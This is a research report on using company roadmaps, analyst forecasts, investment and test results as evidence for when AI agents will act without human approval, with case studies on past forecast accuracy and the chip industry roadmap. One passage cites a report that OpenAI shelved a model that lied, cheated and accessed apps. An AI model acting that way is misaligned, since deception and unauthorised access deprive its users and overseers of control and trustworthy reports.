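# Company roadmaps, market forecasts and investment as evidence about future AI autonomy

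## What is being forecast, and what counts as evidence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 agents, 24 of which were released or gained major new agentic abilities in 2024 or 2025. People who assess AI risk want to know how soon such agents will take consequential actions in real use, such as paying an invoice or altering a live database, without a person approving each one. This is called autonomous deployment, and it matters because an approval step lets someone stop a harmful action before it happens.

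An assessor estimating the date of autonomous deployment will usually have four kinds of document: an AI company's launch plan, an analyst firm's adoption figure, a record of spending on data centres, and a test result. None of them contains the date, so the assessor has to work out which event each document concerns, and then how far it should change the estimate.

### Capability, launch, use and approval

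A forecast that "agents will arrive by 2027" could mean that a system able to do the work exists, that a company sells it, that many people use it, or that those people have stopped checking what it does. These events can happen years apart, and some may never happen even if others do.

A capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and that outsiders expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. An assessor who counted only launches would have missed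 the model, and relying on the launch plan would have led them to expect a release that didn't happen.

ChatGPT Agent, also from OpenAI, did launch. It operates websites on a user's behalf and was open to the public by the end of 2025. But a launch is weak evidence of use. Staufer and colleagues included some products in their index because of the developer's market value, and a highly valued company's agent can still have few users.

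A better example of wide use is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the first half of 2026, it normally asked the user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped them. On 14 August, Anthropic moved a large group of users towards autonomous deployment by changing the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. An automated check now allows actions it classes as safe and blocks risky ones, without a person approving each step. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

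*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research institute RAND, divides AI progress into three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system first has a given capability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows include that capability. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. On this scheme, a launch falls between the first two stages.

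The gaps between stages vary widely. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast transformation. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap may come from how the questions were worded rather than from a belief that deployment will be slow.

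RAND's stages don't measure how much a person still approves, which needs a separate scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to an older ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice, so a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task.

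*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first grade an agent's capability, which sets the upper limit on its autonomy. They then decide how much autonomy to permit, based on the possible damage, whether anyone can undo it, and who is accountable for it. Autonomous deployment begins roughly where the scale passes from "eyes on", where a person supervises the agent's actions, to "mind on", where a person sets goals and limits but does not approve each step. ExxonMobil gives one of its data-engineering agents less autonomy than its assessed capability would allow, and Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at "eyes on" or lower.

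Products at the same stage can therefore differ widely in how much human approval they require. ChatGPT Agent asks for the user's consent before a checkout. Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, proceeds without further approval once it has been given an instruction. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run without it. Adoption figures do not distinguish between these products. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which humans verified 69% of the decisions that agents made in large enterprises.

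### Who produces the evidence, and what they gain

A *roadmap* is a company's or an industry's public statement of what it intends to build and by when. Executives write it for investors, customers, possible recruits and governments. The best reason to read roadmaps is that executives know more than outsiders about unreleased systems. But they also benefit directly when people believe the roadmap, because a company with a credible plan finds it easier to raise money and hire. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts draw funding and talent into the whole field and may speed it up. A roadmap can therefore help bring about what it predicts.

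A *market forecast* is an analyst firm's projection of sales, spending or adoption for a class of product. Gartner, for example, expects up to 40% of enterprise applications to include specialised agents by the end of 2026, compared with less than 5% in 2025. The readers are mostly managers deciding what to buy. Forrester's *Are we ready to talk AGI yet*, for instance, addresses "enterprise leaders" making long-term decisions. Analyst firms sell research and advice, and forecasts of upheaval bring them customers. Staufer and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest and hype around figures such as the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of US economic value by 2030. Warnings sell advice too, so the incentive does not always favour optimism. Gartner also forecasts that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

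An *investment flow* is money committed to a technology, including funding rounds, long-term purchase contracts and capital expenditure (here mostly on data centres and chips). Companies report it to shareholders and regulators, and misreporting carries legal penalties. A company that has spent heavily still gains if investors believe the spending will pay off. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a robust signal of the industry's belief in near-term progress, but not of progress itself. A firm may also spend because it fears that a rival will succeed first, or because it has few comparable investments available.

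A *capability test* is a set of tasks with defined scoring that measures what an AI system can do. Universities, nonprofits and the AI companies themselves produce these tests for developers, buyers and governments. One common result is a time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an agent completes half the time. A high score helps a company sell its model, and a test that companies adopt brings its makers funding and attention. These interests can overlap, as when OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians had not known this, and it was disclosed only on the day OpenAI announced the performance of its model o3.

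Unlike these four, *field evidence* (measurements of how people use agents in actual work) mostly describes the present. This report uses it mainly to check the forecasts.

### Cheap statements and costly signals

Every producer of these statements gains something from being believed, so an assessor needs a way to tell which statements are still informative. The standard account begins with Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises. An employer cannot see an applicant's ability but can see a diploma. If education is sufficiently harder for low-ability applicants than for high-ability ones, only high-ability applicants find the diploma worth getting for the higher wage, so it reveals their ability. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) gives the general condition that a signal works only if faking it leaves the sender worse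 off overall. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) gives a corporate example from environmental reporting. Any firm can publish a net-zero pledge whatever its emissions, but shutting down a coal boiler requires a change in its operations.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will lose the sender money, reputation or political standing if they back down or fail to make good. A chief executive who names a month and a measurable result sends such a signal, which CSET calls "tying hands", because failure will be public. A promise of more autonomous agents soon carries no such risk. CSET also lists sunk costs, which the sender bears from the start, installment costs, which fall due later, and reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can partly recover. As a bet on autonomous agents, a data centre is closer to a reducible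 cost than a sunk one, because if those agents fail to appear the owner can still rent out the chips for chatbots or video.

People can also disagree about whether an act cost anything. In April 2026 Anthropic described a powerful new model, Mythos, and withheld it from general release. The podcast host Rob Wiblin called the decision costly because the model would probably have pushed the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Anthropic may have been building excitement for a model that was not ready to sell. The announcement alone could not show whether Mythos was ready, and so whether withholding it cost Anthropic much revenue.

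### How far evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule turns these judgements into arithmetic:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 0.25, that by the end of next year a certain firm's agent will issue refunds without an employee approving them. (All numbers here are invented.) The firm then announces at its annual conference that autonomous agents are coming next year. If the claim is true, the probability of that announcement is perhaps 0.95. If the claim is false, the firm would probably make the announcement anyway, say with probability 0.90, because its rivals have all done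 so and its sales staff need something to show. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.95/0.90 or about 1.06, raises the estimate from 20% to 21%. Silence would have been more informative, because its ratio is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, which would lower the estimate to 11%.

Suppose the firm instead offers to reimburse its customers for every mistaken refund. A firm with a reliable agent might do this 30% of the time, but a firm without one would do it perhaps 5% of the time, because the payouts would be expensive. The ratio is 6, so the estimate rises to 60%. The offer is strong evidence even though most firms with reliable agents wouldn't make it.

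A likelihood ratio is specific to one piece of evidence and one claim. An excellent test result may have a ratio of 10 for the claim that an agent *can* process refunds, but barely more than 1 for the claim that a bank will let it do so alone. Ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the claim. Sarma and colleagues describe a circularity in which the firms with the largest investments often make the boldest predictions, so that spending and forecasts reinforce each other. If an analyst then bases an adoption figure on the same firms' plans, an assessor who gives the spending, the forecast and the adoption figure a ratio of 2 each and multiplies them to get 8 may have counted one belief three times.

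### Scoring a forecast

Checking a forecast requires a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether it came true. For Gartner's 40%, the rule must define "enterprise application" and specify whether an agent nobody switches on counts as included. The phrase "up to" also makes the forecast hard to check, because read literally it allows any lower number. But a precise criterion can change what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms have to narrow "AGI" to something verifiable, and that the narrower target is easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier.

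Dates also need a stated tolerance. If a company promises an agent for December 2026 and delivers it in March 2027, that counts as a miss under a strict rule. For most risk planning, a three-month delay hardly matters if the forecast was made three years ahead, but it matters a good deal if the forecast was made three months ahead, so it is reasonable to set the tolerance in proportion to the lead time. The scorer has to choose the tolerance before looking at the results. The usual measure for a forecast given as a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

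A set of scored forecasts yields a base rate, the share of similar past forecasts that came true. This is the natural source for the "odds before" in Bayes' rule. If 3 of 10 comparable promises came true on time, the starting odds are 3 to 7. Deciding which promises are comparable is the hard part. A company's record on launch dates is a poor guide to when its customers will let an AI act without their approval, because the company does not control that decision.

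A forecaster's errors can show bias, a consistent lean in one direction, or scatter, a wide spread around the average. If five predicted events arrive 2, 2, 3, 1 and 2 years late, the forecaster has a bias of two years and little scatter, and a reader can correct for it by adding two years to the next date. Another forecaster's events arrive 6 years early, 5 late, 1 early, 6 late and 4 early. The average error is zero, but any single date from this forecaster is nearly useless, and no correction will help. Both calculations need events that have happened. A prediction still unfulfilled long after its date has no final error, and leaving it out makes an over-optimistic forecaster look accurate.

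## How technology and market forecasts have fared when checked

Few researchers have estimated a base rate for technology forecasts by collecting old ones and checking how each turned out. The success rates they found range from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a success.

### Forecasts with dates

The most cited figures come from a study by the Tauri Group, a consultancy, for the US Department of Defense. Its analysts checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported the results, counting a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. A forecast made in 1990 for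 the year 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, about 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, against 14% of longer ones, according to the summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018).

The permitted error grows with the horizon, from eighteen months either way for a five-year forecast to six years either way for a twenty-year one. The long forecasts did worse despite this much wider margin. A forecast also fails if its event happens too early. That suits risk work, where a dangerous capability that arrives five years early may be a bigger problem than one that arrives five years late.

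Fye and colleagues recorded nine attributes of each forecast, such as the type of technology and the type of publication. Only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, but expert panels had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

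They also found that forecasters were as likely to name a date that was too late as one that was too early. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the comparison leaves out every prediction that has not yet come true.

The Tauri Group repeated the exercise in 2012 with 1,055 verified forecasts, about half of them specific enough to check. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, according to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. This time events tended to happen earlier than forecast. The analysts also tried and failed to build a model that could predict a forecast's accuracy from its attributes. Knowing the method and horizon helps in estimating how accurate a batch of forecasts will be, but it does not help much in identifying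 which ones will come true.

A later study by the same team, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, complicates the finding about horizons. It applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts from 16 documents chosen by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. The documents looked ten or more years ahead and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Accuracy did not fall with distance. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. These rates are higher than the earlier 14%, possibly because of how the documents were chosen. Open Philanthropy selected them partly for analytical rigour, whereas the earlier studies drew on a wide range of public sources. Easy population forecasts do not explain the difference, because the technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time. An assessor who takes 14% or 37% as the starting probability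 for a long-range technology forecast is in effect judging which of these collections it resembles.

It is also hard to separate the effect of method from the effect of the source document. In Mullins's sample, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts from expert panels 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and nearly all the quantitative ones came from three documents. Success rates for those three ranged from 20% (two out of ten, on agriculture) to 68% (19 out of 28, from NASA), a wider gap than the one between the two methods.

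Energy provides better evidence for the advantage of trends, because predicted costs can be compared directly with actual ones. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison in which experience curves, which project falling costs from growing production, outperformed experts' estimates. The same article describes a method that combines trends with expert judgement. Researchers asked experts to rate the complexity of a technology's components and how much customisation they needed, then inferred the rate of cost reduction from older technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. Trends still need judgement, because someone has to choose which curve to fit. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews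 25 studies of such methods and notes that the field has no generally accepted best method.

Whether a success rate of about a third is good depends on how hard the events were to predict. Fye's and Mullins's teams both worked out how often random guesses would succeed and report that most methods did better. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, does not find these comparisons convincing. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) points out that a forecaster can score well by making only easy predictions, for example that the world's population will exceed five billion. A fair comparison needs a simple rival forecast of the same events, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a straight line through past data. Historical studies rarely have such a forecast. They also rarely have stated probabilities, which matter because a 50%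 success rate means something different for a forecaster who was 50% confident than for one who was 90% confident.

### Information technology and physical technology

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight experts judge the list. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that the experts rated each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". A forecast counted as good and timely if its average rating was in the top two grades, and about 45% qualified. The best-rated items included pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to home receivers. Among the worst were human hibernation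 and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener added that they would probably endorse 90–95% of these judgements. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred to come true. He supports this reading with a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated at even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they must have given the first hundred more than that. If they gave each of the hundred a 92.5% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was 0.47, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. If they meant only that most of the items had a good chance, they were less overconfident, but Muehlhauser thinks they were still overconfident.

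Later experts have also been overconfident. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* pooled 16 exercises in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of five energy technologies, and it describes overconfidence as a persistent problem in such work. Experts in such exercises give a range as well as a best guess. When they are overconfident, their ranges are too narrow, so the true value falls outside them more often than it should.

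Other graders have scored Kahn and Wiener's forecasts differently. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book and counted 12 (37.5%) as correct under the 30% rule. Hines, a professional futurist working alone, graded the list of one hundred and judged that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% were close. Counting the close ones would raise the score to 74%.

More usefully, Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright hypothesizes that by 1967 computing and communications equipment had been getting more capable and less expensive for long enough that a forecaster could extend the trends. Fye and colleagues also report that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, though they found nothing in their data to explain this.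 The textbook chapter *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes a 1976 study by George Wise that sorted forecasts into 18 areas of technology and found success rates from 18% in housing to 78% in the best area.

Kott and Perconti found the same pattern in military technology. They extracted 81 predictions for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Predictions about information, such as sensing and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and predictions about physical systems, such as vehicles, armour and missiles, averaged 0.65. Predictions about weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

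The average of 0.76 was scored under much more lenient rules than Fye's 14%. A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had demonstrated a working and tested system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use. A technology that arrived early also counted as a success. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", and they settled disagreements between the scorers. Both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which does the kind of long-range research that such forecasts are meant to guide.

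Kott and Perconti measured whether a predicted system existed. They deliberately ignored how widely armies had fielded it, because that depends on politics and military need. Six of the eight scientists who judged the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned gave it full marks, which is compatible with almost every tank in service still having a crew. Because AI agents are information technology, the better record of forecasts in that field is a reason to trust forecasts of what agents will be able to do, but it offers much less support for forecasts of when organisations will let them do it.

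Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they scored only what the forecasters predicted and did not count the new technologies that all of them missed. Most of this literature has the same gap, and for people concerned with risk, such misses may be the most serious errors.

### Forecasts of markets

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) examined both the picks on and the omissions from *MIT Technology Review*'s annual list of ten emerging technologies. In 2001 the magazine said its picks would "soon have a profound impact on the economy". Funk looked up the market size, in most cases for 2015, of the 40 picks from 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. Four had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Twenty-one were below $1 billion, including 14 below $100 million. Seven, including "mechatronics", were too vague for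 Funk to identify a market.

Meanwhile, the magazine never picked eight technologies that had barely begun when its lists appeared and had since passed $10 billion. Smartphones had reached $400 billion and cloud computing $175 billion. Funk does not claim that the eight are a complete list, so the magazine picked at most a third of the large new markets.

The result depends somewhat on Funk's choices. He was generous in crediting "data mining" with the whole market for big data, but the date of his check may have counted against the forecasts. Natural language processing, a pick from 2001, had a market of only $1–5 billion at the time. The field later produced ChatGPT, and a grader today would probably count it as a hit. However, *Technology Review* said "soon", and fourteen years is longer than that suggests.

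Analyst firms make narrower predictions, and the trade publication Tech Monitor collected several that went wrong. In 2011 the market research firm IDC predicted that Microsoft's Windows Phone would overtake Apple's iOS in market share by 2016. In the last quarter of 2016, Windows Phone had less than 1% of the smartphone market.

This error was about which product would win, so it is little evidence of whether IDC understood the growth of smartphones in general. Picking the winner among similar technologies seems to be hard for everyone. HSE University gives the same explanation for errors in Japanese surveys of transport experts, who had difficulty foreseeing that battery-powered cars would beat hydrogen cars. A forecast that a particular company's agent will dominate an industry should therefore get less weight than a forecast that the industry will use agents.

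Analysts also make forecasts that are too low. Early in 2009, during the financial crisis, Gartner projected the "sharpest unit decline in history" for personal computers. Later that year it reported the strongest growth rate in seven years. Forrester predicted that advertising spending would stop growing in 2018, causing a "painful correction" for agencies and advertising technology firms. Spending rose 6.3% in the United Kingdom, to £23.6 billion, and 4.1% in the United States.

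The British figures are enough to work out a percentage error:

percentage error = (forecast − outcome) ÷ outcome

If British spending of £23.6 billion in 2018 was 6.3% more than the year before, spending in 2017 was about £22.2 billion. Forrester's forecast of no growth was therefore about 6% below the actual figure. The same calculation for the United States gives a forecast about 4% too low. These errors look small because a large market seldom changes much in a year, so almost any sensible forecast of its size will come close. A better test is whether the forecast was more accurate than a simple rule. Forrester's forecast was itself the simplest rule, that next year will be like this year. British spending had already grown for eight years running, and assuming that it would keep growing would have given a more accurate forecast.

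The test is harder to pass in new markets, where the simple rules also fail. A forecast that sales of a new product will grow from $1 billion to $10 billion has an error of 100% if they reach only $5 billion, even though it correctly predicted that the market would grow several times over. Whether that makes it a bad forecast depends on the decision it was used for. The error would be a disaster for a company that had built factories for $10 billion of sales, but a regulator who only wanted to know whether the product would matter could accept it.

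### Do analyst firms publish their accuracy?

Customers complain that they cannot tell how often the analysts are right. Greg Morley, head of IT at United Living, told Tech Monitor he would be keen to subscribe to an independent review of the big firms' predictions. Renee Murphy, an analyst at Forrester, replied that the firm reviews its previous year's predictions annually. Gartner pointed to its "rigorous" peer review and its ethical principles, and IDC did not respond.

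Gartner's reply cites peer review, which takes place before publication and so cannot show whether a prediction came true. Forrester's reply is more relevant, but Murphy gave no success rate. The complaint is therefore too strong if it means that the firms never check their forecasts, but fair if it means that customers have no overall score to help them decide how far to trust the next one. There is also little commercial pressure to provide a score. Murphy said that Forrester's predictions on security and risk sell well as they are.

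As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who wrote and funded even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies never checked how accurate the forecasts were. He asks how strong the incentive to be accurate could have been.

### Lists of famous mistakes

Without scores, writers rely on examples like the three above, which are very weak evidence about a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose two firms each make a thousand predictions, and one gets 100 wrong while the other gets 500 wrong. A journalist looking for three embarrassing errors will find them at either firm, so the resulting article should hardly change anyone's opinion of which firm is better.

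A list of failed forecasts also exaggerates the typical error, because its compiler picks the most spectacular ones. People remember the forecast that Windows Phone would pass the iPhone because Windows Phone all but vanished, but they wouldn't retell a forecast that was 15% too high.

The same thing happens with successes. The press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions about 2014 as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti know of no one who has scored them. Muehlhauser observes that in most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works, people list a few prescient predictions or a few badly wrong ones, depending on which side they take.

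In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from the atom, and a report of his speech provoked Leo Szilard into conceiving the nuclear chain reaction. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, a discussion on LessWrong, one side thinks that the error is less surprising because the dismissal helped to bring about its own refutation, and so it is a poor guide to ordinary forecasts. The other side replies that Rutherford could not have foreseen this effect, which shows how unpredictable technology is. A single case is not enough to estimate how often experts who call something impossible turn out to be wrong.

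Systematic studies reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were specific enough to check. The rest may have been more or less accurate than the verified ones, and the sample excluded forecasts that were too vague to check.

### A forecaster that keeps score

The best public record of AI forecasts comes from the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% with half credit for the partial ones.

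Because the list is complete, it avoids the selection problem. However, the authors graded their own predictions, which they acknowledge is a problem, and they publish a justification for every verdict so that readers can dispute it. Generous grading is most likely in the partial verdicts. Counting them all as misses gives a hit rate of 48% and counting them all as hits gives 67%, so the authors' discretion over these verdicts can change the result by up to 19 percentage points. This discretion mattered most for the 2025 predictions, of which two were hits, five partial and three misses.

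Other people who grade their own forecasts tend to report higher figures. Hines puts his and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and says that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. These self-assessments can help a researcher find forecasts worth checking, but the percentages mean little until someone independent has graded the forecasts.

The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison for its record, since most of its predictions concern events that are unlikely in any one year. This is reasonable, but the report does not give probabilities, so no one can tell whether its predictions were overconfident. Accuracy may vary by subject. In the predictions from 2018 to 2024, those about companies' products and behaviour scored 75% with half credit, those about research 63%, and those about investment and geopolitics 38% each. The last two categories contain only four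 predictions each, so changing one verdict could move either score by 25 points.

The forecasters say their misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2023, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They marked this as a miss a year later, but it later came true. Under Fye's 30% rule, a one-year forecast also has to be right to within about four months. A prediction that comes true late is wrong for an investor with money due back in a year, but a government deciding whether to prepare for billion-dollar models over the next five years would have been right to act on this one.

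## Two earlier roadmaps: computer chips and self-driving cars

The semiconductor industry planned its chips up to fifteen years ahead and delivered much of what it planned. Car and technology companies promised driverless cars between 2017 and 2022, and nearly all of them missed their dates by years. Well-informed people set the dates in both cases, so expertise alone does not explain the difference.

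### How Moore's law became a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He projected that this would continue for ten years, taking the number from about 60 to about 64,000. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American, he recalled that the exact number hadn't mattered to him because he only wanted to show that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. The forecast held up better than he had imagined, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years.

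By 1997 Moore thought his law had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they had to keep up with it to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. His example was the Japanese memory-chip industry. Once Japanese firms saw that each generation of chips held four times as much as the last, they knew what to build next, and they became formidable competitors. Moore said much later that the law "almost drove" the industry (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

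Competition explains why each firm tried to keep up, but no firm could do it alone. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software. A chipmaker loses money if its factory is ready a year before the machines, and so does a machine maker if it finishes a year before anyone wants to buy. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, Intel could keep pace with the law only if its suppliers did too. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and then international roadmaps.

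The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, was the work of 839 experts from the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Just over half worked for chipmakers, and most of the others came from suppliers, universities and research institutes. They set targets for measures ranging from the width of a line on a chip to the cost of a pin, for each year to 2007 and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016. If the coordinators brought a key date forward by a year, the targets that depended on it moved forward too. Research funders followed the same dates. Kahng, a long-standing contributor, writes in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that government agencies and industry consortia used the roadmap to set their priorities, and that academics justified their projects with the phrase "According to the ITRS".

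A published date therefore made it more likely that the machines, research money and customers would be ready at the same time. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because there is no second chip industry that developed without a roadmap to compare with.

The contributors also marked in red every target that nobody yet knew how to meet. Some readers treated any number in the tables as certain to happen, which the 2001 edition calls "a serious mistake".

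### What the chip roadmap got right and wrong

The targets for transistor counts held up well. The 2001 edition set a target of 4.4 billion transistors for a high-performance processor in 2013, doubling every three years, which implies about 5.6 billion in 2014. Intel's Xeon Haswell E5, launched that year, had more than 5 billion, according to The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, so the target was off by at most about 10% after thirteen years. However, manufacturers reached the expected count partly by making bigger chips. Kahng reports that server chips had grown to about 530 square millimetres by 2012–2013, whereas the 2001 targets assumed 310.

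Whether chipmakers met the roadmap's targets for line width depends on the definition used. The roadmap measured a generation of chips by half the distance between neighbouring lines, and its target for 2016 was 22 nm. Intel was already selling chips that it called 22 nm in 2012, but Gargini (2023), who chairs the ITRS's successor, complains in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* that companies had begun to choose whatever definition suited them. By the original definition, he puts the most advanced chips of 2023, sold under names like "3 nm", at about 12 nm.

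Gargini also credits the roadmap with bringing several inventions into factories on schedule, but two of them arrived later than the 2001 edition suggested. Its contributors thought that chips might need a new insulating material by about 2005, and that factories might adopt unconventional transistors, such as the fin-shaped FinFET, by about 2007. Intel introduced the insulator in 2007 and the FinFET in 2012. Both forecasts would fail the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used to score forecasts. The contributors moved the dates in later editions, as planners should, but this means that a product can count as "on schedule" because its date was recently changed.

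Their worst error concerned clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. The targets set in 2001 rose from 1.7 GHz (billion cycles per second) that year to 6.7 in 2007, 11.5 in 2010, 19.3 in 2013 and 28.8 in 2016. By Gargini's account, processors never got past 5–6 GHz, so the 2016 target was about five times too high.

The obstacle was heat, which grows with the clock frequency and with the square of the voltage:

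power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance reflects how much circuitry switches in each cycle. The 2001 targets raised the frequency 17-fold by 2016 but cut the voltage from 1.1 to 0.4 volts, which reduces the square of the voltage by a factor of 7.6. If capacitance stayed the same, power would rise about 2.3 times, close to the planned increase from 130 to 288 watts. So the targets were roughly consistent, but they depended on the voltage continuing to fall. It couldn't fall far enough, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current when switched off. At 1.1 volts, a 28.8 GHz processor would use about 2,200 watts by the same arithmetic, instead of the planned 288.

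Engineers had known about this leakage since 1974. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a research note on LessWrong, traces the issue through successive editions of the roadmap and finds that the section on clock speed did not list the limit on power until 2007. That year the contributors cut the expected growth in clock speed from 17% a year to 8%, and they later cut it to 4%. Speeds were already visibly flattening in 2007, but Kahng explains that the contributors didn't forecast zero growth because they feared it would stall work on faster transistors that other products needed.

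This shows a conflict between the two uses of a roadmap. A slightly overambitious target may help coordinate an industry, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a forecast. The LessWrong author asked several insiders whether the early clock-speed projections were failed predictions or aggressive targets. The engineer Robert Dennard, whose 1974 paper had described the leakage, replied, "I cannot comment on wishful thinking vs hard facts." He added that betting against Moore's law had often been a losing game.

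Outsiders treated the targets as predictions. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the source note for a chart by Ray Kurzweil, lists historical figures up to 1999 and ITRS targets for 2001 to 2016, and calls both "data".

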